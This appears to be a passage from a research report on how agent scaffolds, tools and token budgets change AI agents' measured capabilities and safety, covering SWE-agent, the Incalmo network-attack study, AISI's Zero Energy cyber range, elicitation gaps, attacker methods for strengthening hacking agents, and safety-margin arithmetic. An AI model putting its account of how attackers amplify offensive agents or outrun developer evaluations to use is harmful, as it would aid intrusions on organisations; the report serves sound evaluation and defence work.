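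Making actions reversible reduces the number further. Railway's 48-hour delay lets the owner undo a deletion after seeing its effects, rather than having to predict them from a line of code. A delay is less useful for payments and email, which often need to arrive promptly and can't easily be taken back afterward, so the office manager should keep approval prompts on for those.

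## How interface design changes what an agent can accomplish

Two agents with the same model and permissions can get very different amounts done because their scaffolds present the work differently. Suppose the engineer's disk-cleaning agent checks what is on the server. One scaffold returns the names of all 40,000 files, while another returns the ten largest folders with their sizes and shows that the disk is 96% full. Both agents can take the same actions, but the second is much more likely to free up space without deleting the wrong folder.

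A scaffold acts as the model's user interface. It determines which actions are available to the model, how much each action does, what it returns, and how much of the earlier work stays in the model's context. Software designers have made these choices for human users for decades, and several of their ideas also apply to agents.

People mostly use the functions they can see, and a model mostly uses the ones its tool descriptions mention. Both also need feedback. Many shell commands print nothing when they succeed. An experienced programmer knows this, but a model may conclude that the command failed and run it again. A good interface also prevents errors. For instance, a flight booking site can reject a date that doesn't exist, and a scaffold can likewise check an agent's action before carrying it out.

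People can hold only a few things in memory at once, so a good display keeps the important ones on the screen. A model can take in far more text at once, but everything its tools return is added to that text, and the one important line may be hard to find among thousands of irrelevant ones.

### SWE-agent and the plain shell

In *SWE-agent*, Yang and colleagues (2024) introduced the term "agent-computer interface" for this kind of design. They argued that models are a new kind of computer user, with their own strengths and weaknesses, and should have software built for them, as programmers have code editors.

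"SWE-agent: Agent-Computer Interfaces Enable Automated Software Engineering" compared two interfaces on 300 tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real problems reported in public software projects. The agent has to change the project's code so that its tests pass. An agent built on GPT-4 Turbo solved 11.0% of the tasks with a plain Linux shell, and 18.0% with an interface that added special commands for searching, viewing and editing files. A shell can already do all of these things, so the new commands mainly made them easier for the model to do well.

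The researchers then changed one part of the interface at a time.

| Part of the interface | Human-factors idea | Original design (18.0% solved) | Changed version | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File viewer | Visibility | Shows 100 lines at a time | Shows 30 lines | 14.3% |
| File viewer | Visibility | Shows 100 lines at a time | Shows the whole file | 12.7% |
| Search | Feedback | Returns a short list of matches | Shows one match at a time | 12.0% |
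| Search | Feedback | Returns a short list of matches | No special search command | 15.7% |
| Editor | Error prevention | Rejects edits that break the code's syntax | Accepts every edit | 15.0% |
| Editor | Error prevention | Rejects edits that break the code's syntax | No special edit command | 10.3% |
| History | Limits of memory | Keeps the last five results in full and shortens older ones | Keeps everything in full | 15.0% |

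An agent that saw one search match at a time did worse than an agent with no special search command, because it tended to step through every match and use up its budget. A badly designed tool can therefore be worse than none. The smaller differences in the table are less certain. With 300 tasks, a score of 18% has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points, so chance could explain a gap of three points but is a less likely explanation for a gap of six or more.

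These scores are now out of date. In 2025 the same team released mini-SWE-agent, whose only tool is a shell, because newer, better models no longer needed most of the special commands. *From Human Interfaces to Agent Interfaces* (2026) treats agent-computer interfaces as a transitional stage. It argues that developers should redesign software so that machines can call it directly, instead of adapting agents to software made for people. The interface would then be part of the environment, so replacing the scaffold would no longer remove it.

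### Incalmo

A better code editor makes an agent more useful, and similar improvements can make it more dangerous. *Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas et al., 2025) studied this in red teaming, where a friendly team attacks a network to find its weaknesses before a hostile one does. The researchers, from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic, built 40 simulated networks of 22 to 50 computers. They designed ten by hand, drawing on earlier research and reports of real attacks, including the 2017 breach of the credit agency Equifax, and generated the other 30 with an algorithm. In ten networks the agent had to copy sensitive data out, and in the rest it had to gain full control of certain machines.

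The researchers first tried existing systems, in which a model writes shell commands and reads the output. The best of these combined Anthropic's Sonnet 4 with a prompt that an expert at a leading AI company helped write. It still did badly. In the logs, between 47% and 90% of what agents with this prompt did, depending on the model and the network, was irrelevant to any attack that would have worked. Even when they chose a relevant task, they often got the commands wrong. In one run the agent issued 108 commands and accumulated about 54,000 tokens of text (a token is a short piece of a word). One of those commands returned more than 30,000 characters of file locations.

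Incalmo gives the model a different interface, in which it plans with five high-level tasks, such as scanning a network or searching a machine for useful information, instead of writing commands. The model writes a short program that calls these tasks, so one instruction can cover many machines. Ordinary software, written in advance with expert knowledge, then carries out each task. Incalmo keeps a structured record of what the agent has found, which the model can query when it needs a fact, so it no longer has to keep every detail in its text. Incalmo can also suggest possible next moves.

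The main experiment compared the two interfaces on all 40 networks with the same model, Sonnet 4, and gave each five attempts per network.

| Result with Sonnet 4 | Shell | Incalmo |
|---|---|---|
| Networks where it captured at least one key asset in at least one attempt | 3 of 40 | 37 of 40 |
| Networks where it did so in all five attempts | 0 | 28 |
| Networks where it captured every key asset, over all attempts | 0 | 9 |

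The first row uses a lenient measure of success. An agent with a 20% chance of success on each attempt would be expected to pass on about 67% of networks (1 − 0.8^5), and an agent passes on a network with 48 databases if it copies one of them. Both interfaces were held to this measure, yet the shell agent met it only three times and never captured more than 24% of a network's key assets. Incalmo's successful attacks took between 12 and 54 minutes and cost at most $15 in model fees.

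Singer and colleagues then ran Incalmo with ten different models on ten of the networks. Each model succeeded on between six and nine of them. Small models using Incalmo succeeded on nine of the ten networks, while larger models with a shell succeeded on two. On the network based on Equifax, Haiku 3.5, a small and cheap model, copied every database, while Sonnet 4 with a shell got a single file. The interface therefore mattered more than model size, at least among models of that period.

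The networks had no defenders, and the attacks used only publicly known vulnerabilities, so the results don't show whether Incalmo could get past an alert security team. The three networks where Incalmo failed had to be scanned from both inside and outside, and the planning model didn't seem to account for possible differences between the two scans.

### The model's gain or the software's?

Incalmo may add more than an interface. SWE-agent's file viewer only helps the model read, whereas Incalmo's components do work that the model had been getting wrong and contain knowledge that it may lack.

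Singer and colleagues ran two further tests that help to separate the effects of Incalmo's parts. In one, they replaced the five high-level tasks with 19 low-level ones, which mirrored the library that Incalmo's own components draw on. The models still had the record of the network and the suggestions, but none of the ten models succeeded on any of the ten networks. The individual pieces of expert code were evidently not enough without the code that selects and combines them.

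In the other test, the researchers kept the high-level tasks but replaced the expert-written components with agents built on Sonnet 3.5. The system failed on all three networks when they replaced all five components. When they replaced only one, it could succeed on all three, depending on which one. They limited each model-based component to ten interactions per task, which may have hurt its performance, though results with Sonnet 4 were similar. Planning in larger steps was therefore not enough either, because the model also needed competent software to carry out the plan.

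The record-keeping and suggestions made less difference. Without them, the planning model succeeded on one to five fewer networks out of ten, depending on which model was used.

The language model seems to matter too, since expert software without one also failed. Caldera, a popular red-teaming tool with more than 1,000 built-in actions and fixed strategies for choosing among them, made almost no progress on the same ten networks and often attacked the machine it was running from. The comparison is imperfect because Caldera's components differ from Incalmo's. A cleaner test would put a simple script in charge of Incalmo's own components. The script might get quite far by following the next moves that Incalmo can already suggest.

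Let s be the number of networks that Incalmo's software would capture with such a script in place of the model. Then

what the software adds to the model = 37 − 3 = 34

what the model adds to the software = 37 − s

If s is close to zero, as Caldera's failure suggests, the two contributions add up to about 71 networks, although the whole system captured only 37. The sum is too large because most of the successes needed both parts, and each calculation credits those successes entirely to one part. There is no single right answer to what percentage of the gain is due to the model, just as there is none to what percentage of a rectangle's area is due to its width.

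Anyone predicting what attackers will be able to do next needs to know how much of an attack's success comes from the model and how much from the expert software. The distinction doesn't matter to a company already under attack, because the attacker has both. Expert software helps only where its writers' knowledge applies. Incalmo's components rely on known vulnerabilities, many of which a company can remove by installing security updates promptly. Those updates would protect the company less against a more able model, which might find a route that nobody has written down.

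Restricting access to the strongest models may reduce risk less if good software lets a small model carry out most of an attack, because an attacker who can't get the strongest model may not need it.

### Zero Energy

In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) provided much stronger evidence of what the model can contribute. It describes a test on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security controls. AISI's earlier simulation, The Last Ones, was small and weakly defended. AISI did not deliberately plant any way to break into Zero Energy, so an agent had to find its own.

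*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the security company SpecterOps helped build the network and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its design. Each agent started on a Linux machine that could connect to the network but had no login for its systems. AISI told the agent to gain administrative control of the research division's Windows machines and told it nothing else.

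EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated fault stopped the twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

The two successful models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. Incalmo supplied ready-made components because the models of 2025 couldn't reliably produce working ones. The Astra models made some of what they needed during the attack.

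We can conclude that the model now matters more than the software only if AISI gave all three models the same scaffold and a similar budget. The abstract of AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) names the models and notes that their cyber safeguards were off, but it doesn't describe the scaffold. AISI says that better scaffolding, a bigger budget or a person steering the agent could all improve the results. Even an agent with a perfect score could therefore become faster or handle a harder network.

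Earlier work by AISI more clearly separates the effect of the model from that of the token budget. On a simulated 32-step corporate attack with a budget of 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. This required no particular skill, so someone with no expertise in scaffolds can still make an agent more capable by paying for a longer run.

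### What the setup error changes

Because of a mistake in a router's configuration, the agents on Zero Energy could reach protected internal services directly from their starting machine. AISI had intended them to first break into the computers on the network's outer edge.

The probability of completing the attack as designed is a product:

P(whole attack) = P(getting past the edge) × P(the rest, once past the edge)

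AISI's runs give good evidence about the second factor. If the runs were independent, 12 successes in 12 attempts would have less than a 5% chance of happening unless GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate were above about 78%. The runs give much weaker evidence about the first factor, because the agents could skip that stage. Given what the Astra models did afterwards, they may well be able to get past the edge too, but finding out would require correcting the router and running the test again.

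The extra access doesn't explain the whole result. GPT-5.6 Sol probably had it too, and if so, access alone wasn't enough and the result also depended on the newer models' ability. An assessor would overstate what the Astra models had shown by ignoring the router, or understate it by attributing the whole result to the router.

Anyone who assesses a configuration from its plans can miss an unintended opening like this one. Specialists built this network and other specialists reviewed its design, yet it still contained the opening. Real networks contain such openings too, so the agents' easier start wasn't necessarily unrealistic.

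In other respects, Zero Energy was easier than a real target. Its machines had automated protection, but no security staff or AI system responded to the intrusion. AISI had switched off one of Windows' protections because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onward. Zorz notes that the network was small and had no cloud services, which most organisations now rely on. A 15-hour run would also give a security team plenty of time to notice the intrusion.

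### Who can get the software

An attacker without access to the strongest models can try to compensate with a better scaffold. Booz Allen, a consultancy that works for the US government, tested 18 models on breaking into a live network. Constantin (2026) reports in *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* that only Claude Mythos finished, but a cheap harness then closed the gap. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) concludes that testing models in isolation "materially understates the risk" and that assessments should cover the whole system of model, harness, tools and autonomy. The company has a commercial interest here, and its report urges the US to speed up work on AI for cyber attack and defence, but its finding fits what Singer and colleagues saw a year earlier with much weaker models.

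Attackers already use ready-made scaffolds that let AI agents automate parts of an attack. *How to Slow Down Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (gHale, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA had responded to numerous incidents in which intruders used such software. The victims included federal agencies, state and local governments, and operators of critical infrastructure.

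A developer can restrict who uses its strongest model, as Anthropic does with Mythos, but not who uses scaffolds that other people write. Singer and colleagues published Incalmo's code. They acknowledge that attackers could use it, but argue that such tools have historically helped defenders more. They also warned the leading AI companies so that the companies could watch for such use and build safeguards. The warning helps when a model runs on a company's servers, but when an attacker runs a downloaded model on his own computer, no company can notice that he has given it a better scaffold.

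## How far test results understate an agent's ability

An attacker who runs a downloaded model in a better scaffold than its developer used may get results that never appeared in the developer's tests. Researchers call the difference between the two results the elicitation gap. Its size depends on how much the attacker can spend, so the definition needs a budget B, which can be a number of tokens, dollars or hours:

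G(B) = S*(B) − S_measured

S_measured is the model's score in the test. S*(B) is the highest score anyone could get from the same model on the same tasks within a budget B, using any scaffold, tools and prompts.

Nobody can try every scaffold, so S*(B) is unknown. Suppose an agent scores 40% in its developer's test, and another team gets it to 55% within the budget with a different scaffold. The gap is then at least 15 points, but a third team might get a higher score. If the second team had also scored 40%, the lower bound would be zero, but the real gap could still be large.

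The best of several scores may be too high even as a lower bound on ability, because the highest score tends to be a lucky one. If three equally good scaffolds each tended to solve about half of 50 tasks, their highest and lowest scores would differ by about 12 percentage points on average through chance alone, assuming independent results. Running every scaffold on the same tasks reduces this noise but doesn't remove it.

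### Large gaps

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three scaffolds on GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose assistants that require web browsing, file reading and multi-step reasoning. The simplest scaffold, ReAct, has the model alternate between reasoning and acting. The second divides the work between a planner, an actor and a rater, and the third has the model write a plan and then carry it out. Starace ran five models on 139 questions at two levels of difficulty, with three attempts per question and the models' extended reasoning switched off.

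The largest gap within one model was 28 percentage points. On the harder questions, Opus 4.7 scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater. The 84% excludes 43 of 258 attempts, which failed because Anthropic's service had begun returning an error code that the testing software didn't recognise. No ReAct attempts were affected. Counting all 43 as failures would lower the score to 70% and the gap to 14 points, while counting them all as successes would widen the gap to 31 points. The error tended to occur after the software had cut parts of a long history, so the lost attempts were probably harder than average and the gap is probably somewhat below 28 points.

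The scaffolds also had different tools. ReAct had a web browser, while the other two had a search tool and a text editor, so the 28 points reflect the tools as well as the design of the loop. The two scaffolds with identical tools differed by only 1 to 4 points for Opus 4.7 on the harder questions. The loop mattered more for other models. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 11 points higher when it wrote a full plan first, while Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, scored at least 20 points lower when it did the same.

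The difference was larger on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers using the papers' code and data. Opus 4.5 scored 42% in CORE-Agent, a scaffold the benchmark's team had built to compare models under the same conditions. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reports that the same model scored 78% when the researcher Nicholas Carlini ran it in Claude Code.

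The team then corrected the grading of eight tasks and dropped one that had become impossible, which raised the score to 95%. Some of the rejected answers were correct but used methods the grading didn't allow for. These errors were hardly noticeable when the team created the benchmark, because the best agents scored around 20% at the time. A better scaffold would not have recovered these points, and a tester looking for dangerous abilities could also mark correct answers wrong.

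In *PostTrainBench*, Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave agents ten hours on one high-end chip to train small language models to do better on a chosen test. GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored about 20% in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold, but 7.7% in OpenCode, an open-source scaffold in which they ran it only once. The small models scored 7.5% without this training. A tester who had used only OpenCode might have concluded that GPT-5.1 Codex Max couldn't do this work.

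### Small gaps

METR reports models' abilities as time horizons. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person two hours. METR usually measures time horizons with ReAct or with Triframe, a scaffold in which the model proposes several actions, rates them and carries out the best. Some readers doubted the results because Anthropic and OpenAI had put far more work into their own scaffolds, Claude Code and Codex, than had gone into the ones METR used.

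In February 2026 METR tested that objection by resampling its results many times and counting how often each scaffold came out ahead. With Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, about what chance would give. With GPT-5, Codex beat METR's Triframe in 14.5% of the samples, which favours Triframe but isn't statistically significant.

The commercial products may have had no advantage because people normally use them interactively and can ask the agent to try again. In the transcripts, GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering further help, although there was no user to reply. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code worked through a four-step plan, realised at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. METR also says that its adaptations of both products were rough and that better prompting might help moderately.

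Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models in three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks for *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML. The same model's pass rates differed by 0 to 8 percentage points between scaffolds. The 95% confidence interval for the largest difference was 0 to 18 points, so a study this small could easily have missed a gap that matters.

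The scaffolds differed much more in token use. OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose, the most efficient of the three. Vats and Golev acknowledge that part of this gap may come from differences in how tokens were counted. Goose's reported total for one model is roughly 750 tokens per turn, which seems too few for an agent that sends its growing history back to the model each turn. But even if the true ratio is only four to one, an attacker with a fixed budget could make four attempts with Goose for every one with OpenCode.

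*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) tested scaffolds for machine-learning engineering. Most of its results come from MLE-bench, which uses past data-science competitions and awards agents medals based on how they compare with the human entrants. In the simplest arrangement, a model wrote a complete program in a chat and saw the error messages if the program failed. Letting the model explore the files and run its own code made the largest difference in the study.

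Most further additions made no significant difference. Brilliantov and colleagues tried several methods of searching among solutions, then removed them and let one agent work for the full 24 hours with a few simple tools. This plain agent won more medals than any version with an imposed search method. Having it delegate work to other agents didn't help. When three copies shared a machine and could message each other, the medal rate fell from 55.7% to 33.3%. With GLM 5.2, a strong open model, the plain agent won medals in 62.5% of competitions, compared with 47.1% for the best of four published systems.

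The researchers built the plain agent themselves, so they may have tuned it better than the other systems, although they did repair and adjust those. The result also fits *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026), which tested 35 releases of coding scaffolds with the same model and, according to Brilliantov and colleagues, found no statistically significant improvement over time.

### Testing the explanations

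Three of these studies tested Opus 4.5 in Claude Code against another scaffold, so the studies' use of different models probably doesn't fully explain their conflicting results.

| Tasks | Opus 4.5 in Claude Code | Opus 4.5 in the other scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducing scientific papers (CORE-Bench) | 78% | 42% in CORE-Agent |
| Training small models (PostTrainBench) | 17.1% | 17.3% in OpenCode |
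| METR's time-horizon tasks | No significant difference | No significant difference in ReAct |

With the newer model, Claude Code was far ahead of only CORE-Agent. CORE-Agent apparently hindered that model but suited the older Opus 4.1, which scored 51% with it, almost 10 points more than with Claude Code. The benchmark's creators guess that either Anthropic tuned its 4.5 models to work with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions helped weaker models and held back stronger ones.

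Comparing models in a single scaffold can be misleading, because their ranking may change in another. Opus 4.5 scored 9 points lower than its predecessor in CORE-Agent but more than 35 points higher in Claude Code.

Other studies support fit as an explanation. In *Finding the Right Fit* (2026), Claude beat GPT on hard command-line tasks in one scaffold, OpenHands, but lost in three others, by as much as 30 points. Using the developer's own scaffold didn't guarantee the best result, since GPT never got its highest score in Codex. Scores often depended on whether the scaffold reported failures in a form the model could use. *When Agents Fail* (2026) likewise found that the best of four scaffolds varied by model, and that the choice of scaffold changed MiniMax M3's score by 18 points.

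Fit doesn't always matter this much. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) tested three models on long AI research tasks, and they ranked in the same order in every scaffold. When the researchers kept the best of three attempts, no model's score changed by more than 0.035 between scaffolds. The average of the three attempts varied somewhat more. The scaffolds mainly affected how reliably a model reached its best result, and that reliability matters less to a user who can try again.

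A weak baseline explains some large gaps, particularly when it lacks something the task requires. The clearest example is the chat setup in the machine-learning study. Once a scaffold lets the model run code, read files and see its errors, the remaining differences are often small. This is also the most likely reason METR's 2026 result differs from its earlier findings. According to *Frontier Lag*, METR found in 2024 that elicitation changed results on some agent tasks much more than switching model versions did. METR's 2026 comparison included only competent scaffolds.

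The effect of a scaffold also depends on the kind of task. In the study by Vats and Golev, OpenHands solved 69% of the tasks that required writing a program from scratch, while the other two scaffolds each solved 38%. On machine-learning tasks, OpenHands did worse than both. Averages over all tasks hid these differences. Each of these categories had only eight tasks, so the figures are rough.

Limited budget is the most thoroughly studied explanation. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave models 10 to 1,000 times the usual number of tokens and let them submit up to 999 answers per attempt. They used simple methods that would work on any task, so they regard their results as a lower bound. Scores on advanced mathematics and command-line work kept rising well past the usual limits, while scores on a medical benchmark levelled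 off early.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* suggests that extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running a program. On hacking tasks, raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million lengthened the leading models' time horizon from about 2 hours to 14, measured at 80% success rather than 50%. AISI estimates that the longest task in the suite would take a person 12 hours, so the 14-hour figure is an extrapolation.

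METR also raised the token limit for Opus 4.5 from 8 million to 32 million, in case Claude Code needed more tokens than ReAct, but the time horizon barely changed. This doesn't contradict AISI's result, because METR started from a higher budget and tested different skills. But it does mean an assessor can't assume that a larger budget will have the same effect on different kinds of task.

### Do better models close the gap?

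Stronger models may need less help from their scaffolds. *Beyond the Model* (2026) found that in software engineering, elaborate scaffolds improved on a very simple one by less as the models got stronger. Brilliantov and colleagues saw something similar on MLE-bench. A published system had a higher average than their plain agent only with Gemma 4, the weakest model in that comparison, and even that difference may have been due to chance.

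Starace predicted the same pattern before running the GAIA experiment. The table gives the difference between the best and worst scaffold, in percentage points, for three Claude models of increasing ability. The second figure in each cell excludes the runs spoiled by the unrecognised error code.

| Model | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 23 / 25 | 20 / 26 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 7 / 13 | 10 / 22 |
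| Opus 4.7 | 13 / 3 | 14 / 28 |

With the spoiled runs excluded, the gap shrinks steadily as models get stronger on the easier questions but not on the harder ones, where the strongest model has the largest gap. With all runs included, the middle model has the smallest gap at both difficulty levels. The data support Starace's conclusion that the gap isn't guaranteed to shrink as models improve, but not the stronger claim that it grows with ability, because the largest gap depends on excluding the spoiled runs.

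Scores can't exceed 100%, which probably explains some of the conflict. A model that gets 95% in a poor scaffold can gain at most 5 points from a better one, but the same model might gain 30 points on harder tasks. A shrinking gap between scaffolds on an old benchmark may therefore show only that the benchmark has become easy.

Weak models may gain little from better scaffolding. *HarnessX* (2026) used an automated process to improve scaffolds for coding tasks. The most productive kinds of change fixed 39% to 48% of the tasks they were expected to fix with strong models, but every kind fixed only about 5% with a small model, Qwen3.5-9B. *Beyond the Model* found that, within one family, models of middling ability benefited most from scaffolding. It proposes that very weak models can't use a complex scaffold and very strong ones can often do without it.

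Scaffolds may help most on tasks at the edge of a model's ability. As models improve, the gap would then move to harder tasks. This conjecture would explain why studies find that the gap is shrinking on routine software repairs but not on the harder GAIA questions.

The part of the gap caused by a limited token budget is growing, at least on the hacking tasks AISI studied, because newer models made better use of extra tokens than older ones did. AISI estimated that models' hacking ability improved about 60% faster over the past year when measured at 50 million tokens per task than at 2.5 million. A tester who keeps the same token budget from year to year will therefore understate the ability of new models more than that of old ones.

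### When the attacker improves the agent

The studies so far mostly compare scaffolds built for ordinary work. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) examines how far an attacker could deliberately improve a hacking agent. It assumes the attacker has the model and some computing power but no outside help, such as expert advice or a stronger model. The attacker can improve the agent in five ways, known in the paper as degrees of freedom.

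| Method | What the attacker does | Possible if the target allows only one attempt? |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | Starts the task afresh several times | No |
| More rounds | Lets an attempt run for more turns | Yes |
| Prompt refinement | Has the model rewrite the prompt after each failure | No |
| Self-training | Trains the model on its own successful practice runs | Yes |
| Workflow refinement | Has the model redesign its scaffold on practice tasks | Yes |

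Hacking suits this kind of improvement because the attacker usually knows when he has succeeded. An attacker trying to open a stolen encrypted file on his own computer can fail a thousand times and use up only computing time, though a website may lock him out after a few wrong passwords.

Wei and colleagues measure repeated attempts with a statistic called pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a tester runs a task n times and c of the runs succeed, the estimate for that task is

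pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n, so the fraction is the probability that all k chosen runs are failures. If an agent succeeds in 3 of 12 runs, its pass@1 is 25%. For four attempts, C(9, 4) is 126 and C(12, 4) is 495, so pass@4 is 1 − 126/495, or about 75%.

The tester then averages this over all the tasks, but agents with the same average for single attempts can pose very different risks. If an agent always solves half the tasks and never solves the other half, its pass@1 is 50% and more attempts don't help it. An agent with an even chance on every task has the same pass@1, but its pass@4 is about 94%. A developer who publishes only the average success rate therefore leaves out how much an attacker could gain by retrying.

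The experiments used puzzles from a hacking competition for high-school students. The agent began with an average pass@1 of 0.58. Wei and colleagues raised this by more than 40%, to above 0.81, using eight hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip. The computing cost less than $36. Prompt refinement worked best and took only one extra request to the model after each failure. Self-training also helped, even with just 33 successful practice runs to train on.

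The baseline counts a single attempt, whereas the largest improvements count success in any of several attempts. These improvements include what an attacker gains from retrying, as well as any improvement in the agent's skill. The improvements were smaller against a target that allows only one attempt.

The model, Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, is old and far weaker than current ones, so the exact figures are a poor guide to today's agents. Newer work confirms that letting agents work longer still helps them solve more tasks, at low cost. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the testing company Irregular, found that agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An average run at the higher limit cost around $10. At that price, an agent that succeeds in one run out of 20 costs about $200 per success. Many attackers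 could afford that, even though a 5% score looks low in a table of test results.

Defenders may benefit less than attackers from larger budgets. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that larger budgets raised success in offensive hacking tasks but not reliably in investigations of security incidents. In the investigations, the extra budget often went to more searches after the agent had missed the crucial clue. Attackers can tell when they have got in, but investigators may have no comparable signal that an answer is wrong.

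### What a safety margin would have to cover

Suppose a developer has decided that a model becomes too dangerous to release at a score of T. A measured score just under T isn't enough, because someone else may get a higher one. The developer needs

S_measured + M < T

where the safety margin M is at least as large as G(B), and B is the budget of the most capable attacker the developer is worried about. The known lower bounds can show that a margin is too small. They can't show that it is large enough.

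The margin has to cover larger budgets, repeated attempts, grading errors and scaffolds that fit the model better than the developer's own. If attackers can obtain the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained network), it also has to cover further training. Adding up the largest figure for each would give a poor estimate, because some overlap and others reinforce each other. For example, an attacker who can try three times may no longer need the more reliable scaffold, and a scaffold that loses track of its work after an hour can't use a ten-hour budget. The developer has to test the combinations an attacker is likely to use, including much larger budgets than usual, and check whether the score is still rising at the largest budget tested.

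Percentage points are also an awkward unit for the margin, because the gap in points depends on how hard the test is and must shrink as the score approaches 100%. A margin in task length or cost per success is easier to relate to harm. For AISI's hacking tasks, a developer that tested with only 2.5 million tokens would need to allow for tasks about seven times as long as its test suggested, before any allowance for a better scaffold.

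Developers rarely justify their margins in this way. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scores companies on whether they have shown that their elicitation matches what likely attackers would do. One framework scored 50% on this criterion. It listed suitable methods, such as further training and tool use, but didn't connect them to any account of what attackers would do.

*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) argues that developers should publish each result as a lower bound, with the test conditions, so that others know what the test left out. It also concedes that the elicitation gap is the best argument for restricting access to a model. A developer that can't set an upper bound on what other people will get out of its model has reason to restrict who can use it.

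A developer that keeps the model on its own servers can start with a modest safety margin, retest when better scaffolds appear, and tighten access if the scores rise. It can't withdraw the weights once it publishes them, so the margin then has to cover every scaffold that anyone builds later, at token prices that may be much lower than today's.

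## Whether tools and scaffolds make a model behave less safely

A safety margin covers an agent's capabilities, but a new tool or scaffold may also change its propensity, meaning what it tends to do. For example, a model that refuses to write a fraudulent email in a chat window might write and send one when it has a mailbox and a customer list, even though the tools haven't changed its skill at writing.

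*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) cites three 2025 studies for the general claim that agents are more prone to unsafe behaviour than their underlying models. Later evidence supports the narrower claim that models often refuse fewer harmful requests when they have tools, though the size of the drop varies widely. A scaffold that adds no powerful tools can improve one model's answers and make another's worse.

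### How the answer options got lost

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) measured the effect of scaffolds by putting the same questions to six models in four conditions and analysing 60,112 responses. The questions came from four benchmarks. BBQ tests for social bias, and TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. A mixture of XSTest and OR-Bench tests whether it refuses harmful requests but not harmless ones. The fourth tests for sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with whatever the user thinks.

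| Condition | How the model reaches an answer | Safe answers |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Answers in a single call | 75.9% |
| ReAct | Alternates reasoning and tool use for up to five rounds | 75.1% |
| Critic | Drafts an answer, which a second copy of the model reviews, and may revise it once | 75.0% |
| Map-reduce | Splits the question into parts, has sub-agents answer them separately, then combines the results | 68.6% |

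ReAct and the critic each lowered the score by less than one point, within the two-point margin that Gringras had registered in advance as negligible. Map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points, or one extra unsafe answer for every 14 questions.

Most of the questions were multiple-choice, which map-reduce handled badly. Suppose a question describes a nurse and an engineer leaving a meeting and asks which of them had arrived late. The options are the nurse, the engineer, and "not enough information", which is the correct answer.

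1. The first call sees the question and its options, and writes sub-questions such as "Which person probably arrived late?"
2. A sub-agent sees only that sub-question. Nothing tells it that "not enough information" is an acceptable answer, so it may guess the engineer.
3. The last call sees the original question, the options and the sub-agents' answers. It has to turn these into a single choice, and it may adopt the guess.

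Gringras logged 150 map-reduce runs to check whether the answer options reached the sub-agents. The options appeared in 75 of the 150 inputs to the first call, but in only 8 of the 423 inputs to sub-agents. In another test, on 200 questions, Opus 4.6 gave 189 safe answers when asked directly and 157 under map-reduce. When Gringras added the options to every sub-agent's prompt, Opus 4.6 gave 186 safe answers. The same change reversed between 40% and 91% of the drop in safe answers in four models but none in Llama 4, so lost options are only part of the explanation. The new prompts also told the sub-agents to take the options into account, and that instruction may itself have helped.

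Removing the answer options doesn't necessarily make a model more biased. In a separate comparison, five models gave unbiased answers to 94.3% of BBQ questions with options and 99.2% without them, although the two formats were scored differently, with a language model judging the open answers and a program checking the multiple-choice ones. The problem under map-reduce may therefore arise when the last call has to fit free-form answers to a fixed list. Whatever the reason, anyone who uses this scaffold for multiple-choice questions like these will get worse answers. But few agents mainly answer multiple-choice questions, so the 7.3-point drop is a poor estimate of how splitting up a task would affect an agent that does other work, such as booking flights.

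Gringras built the test software mainly with Opus 4.6, which was also one of the six models tested. Without Opus 4.6, the map-reduce loss shrinks to 5.6 points.

### What the averages hide

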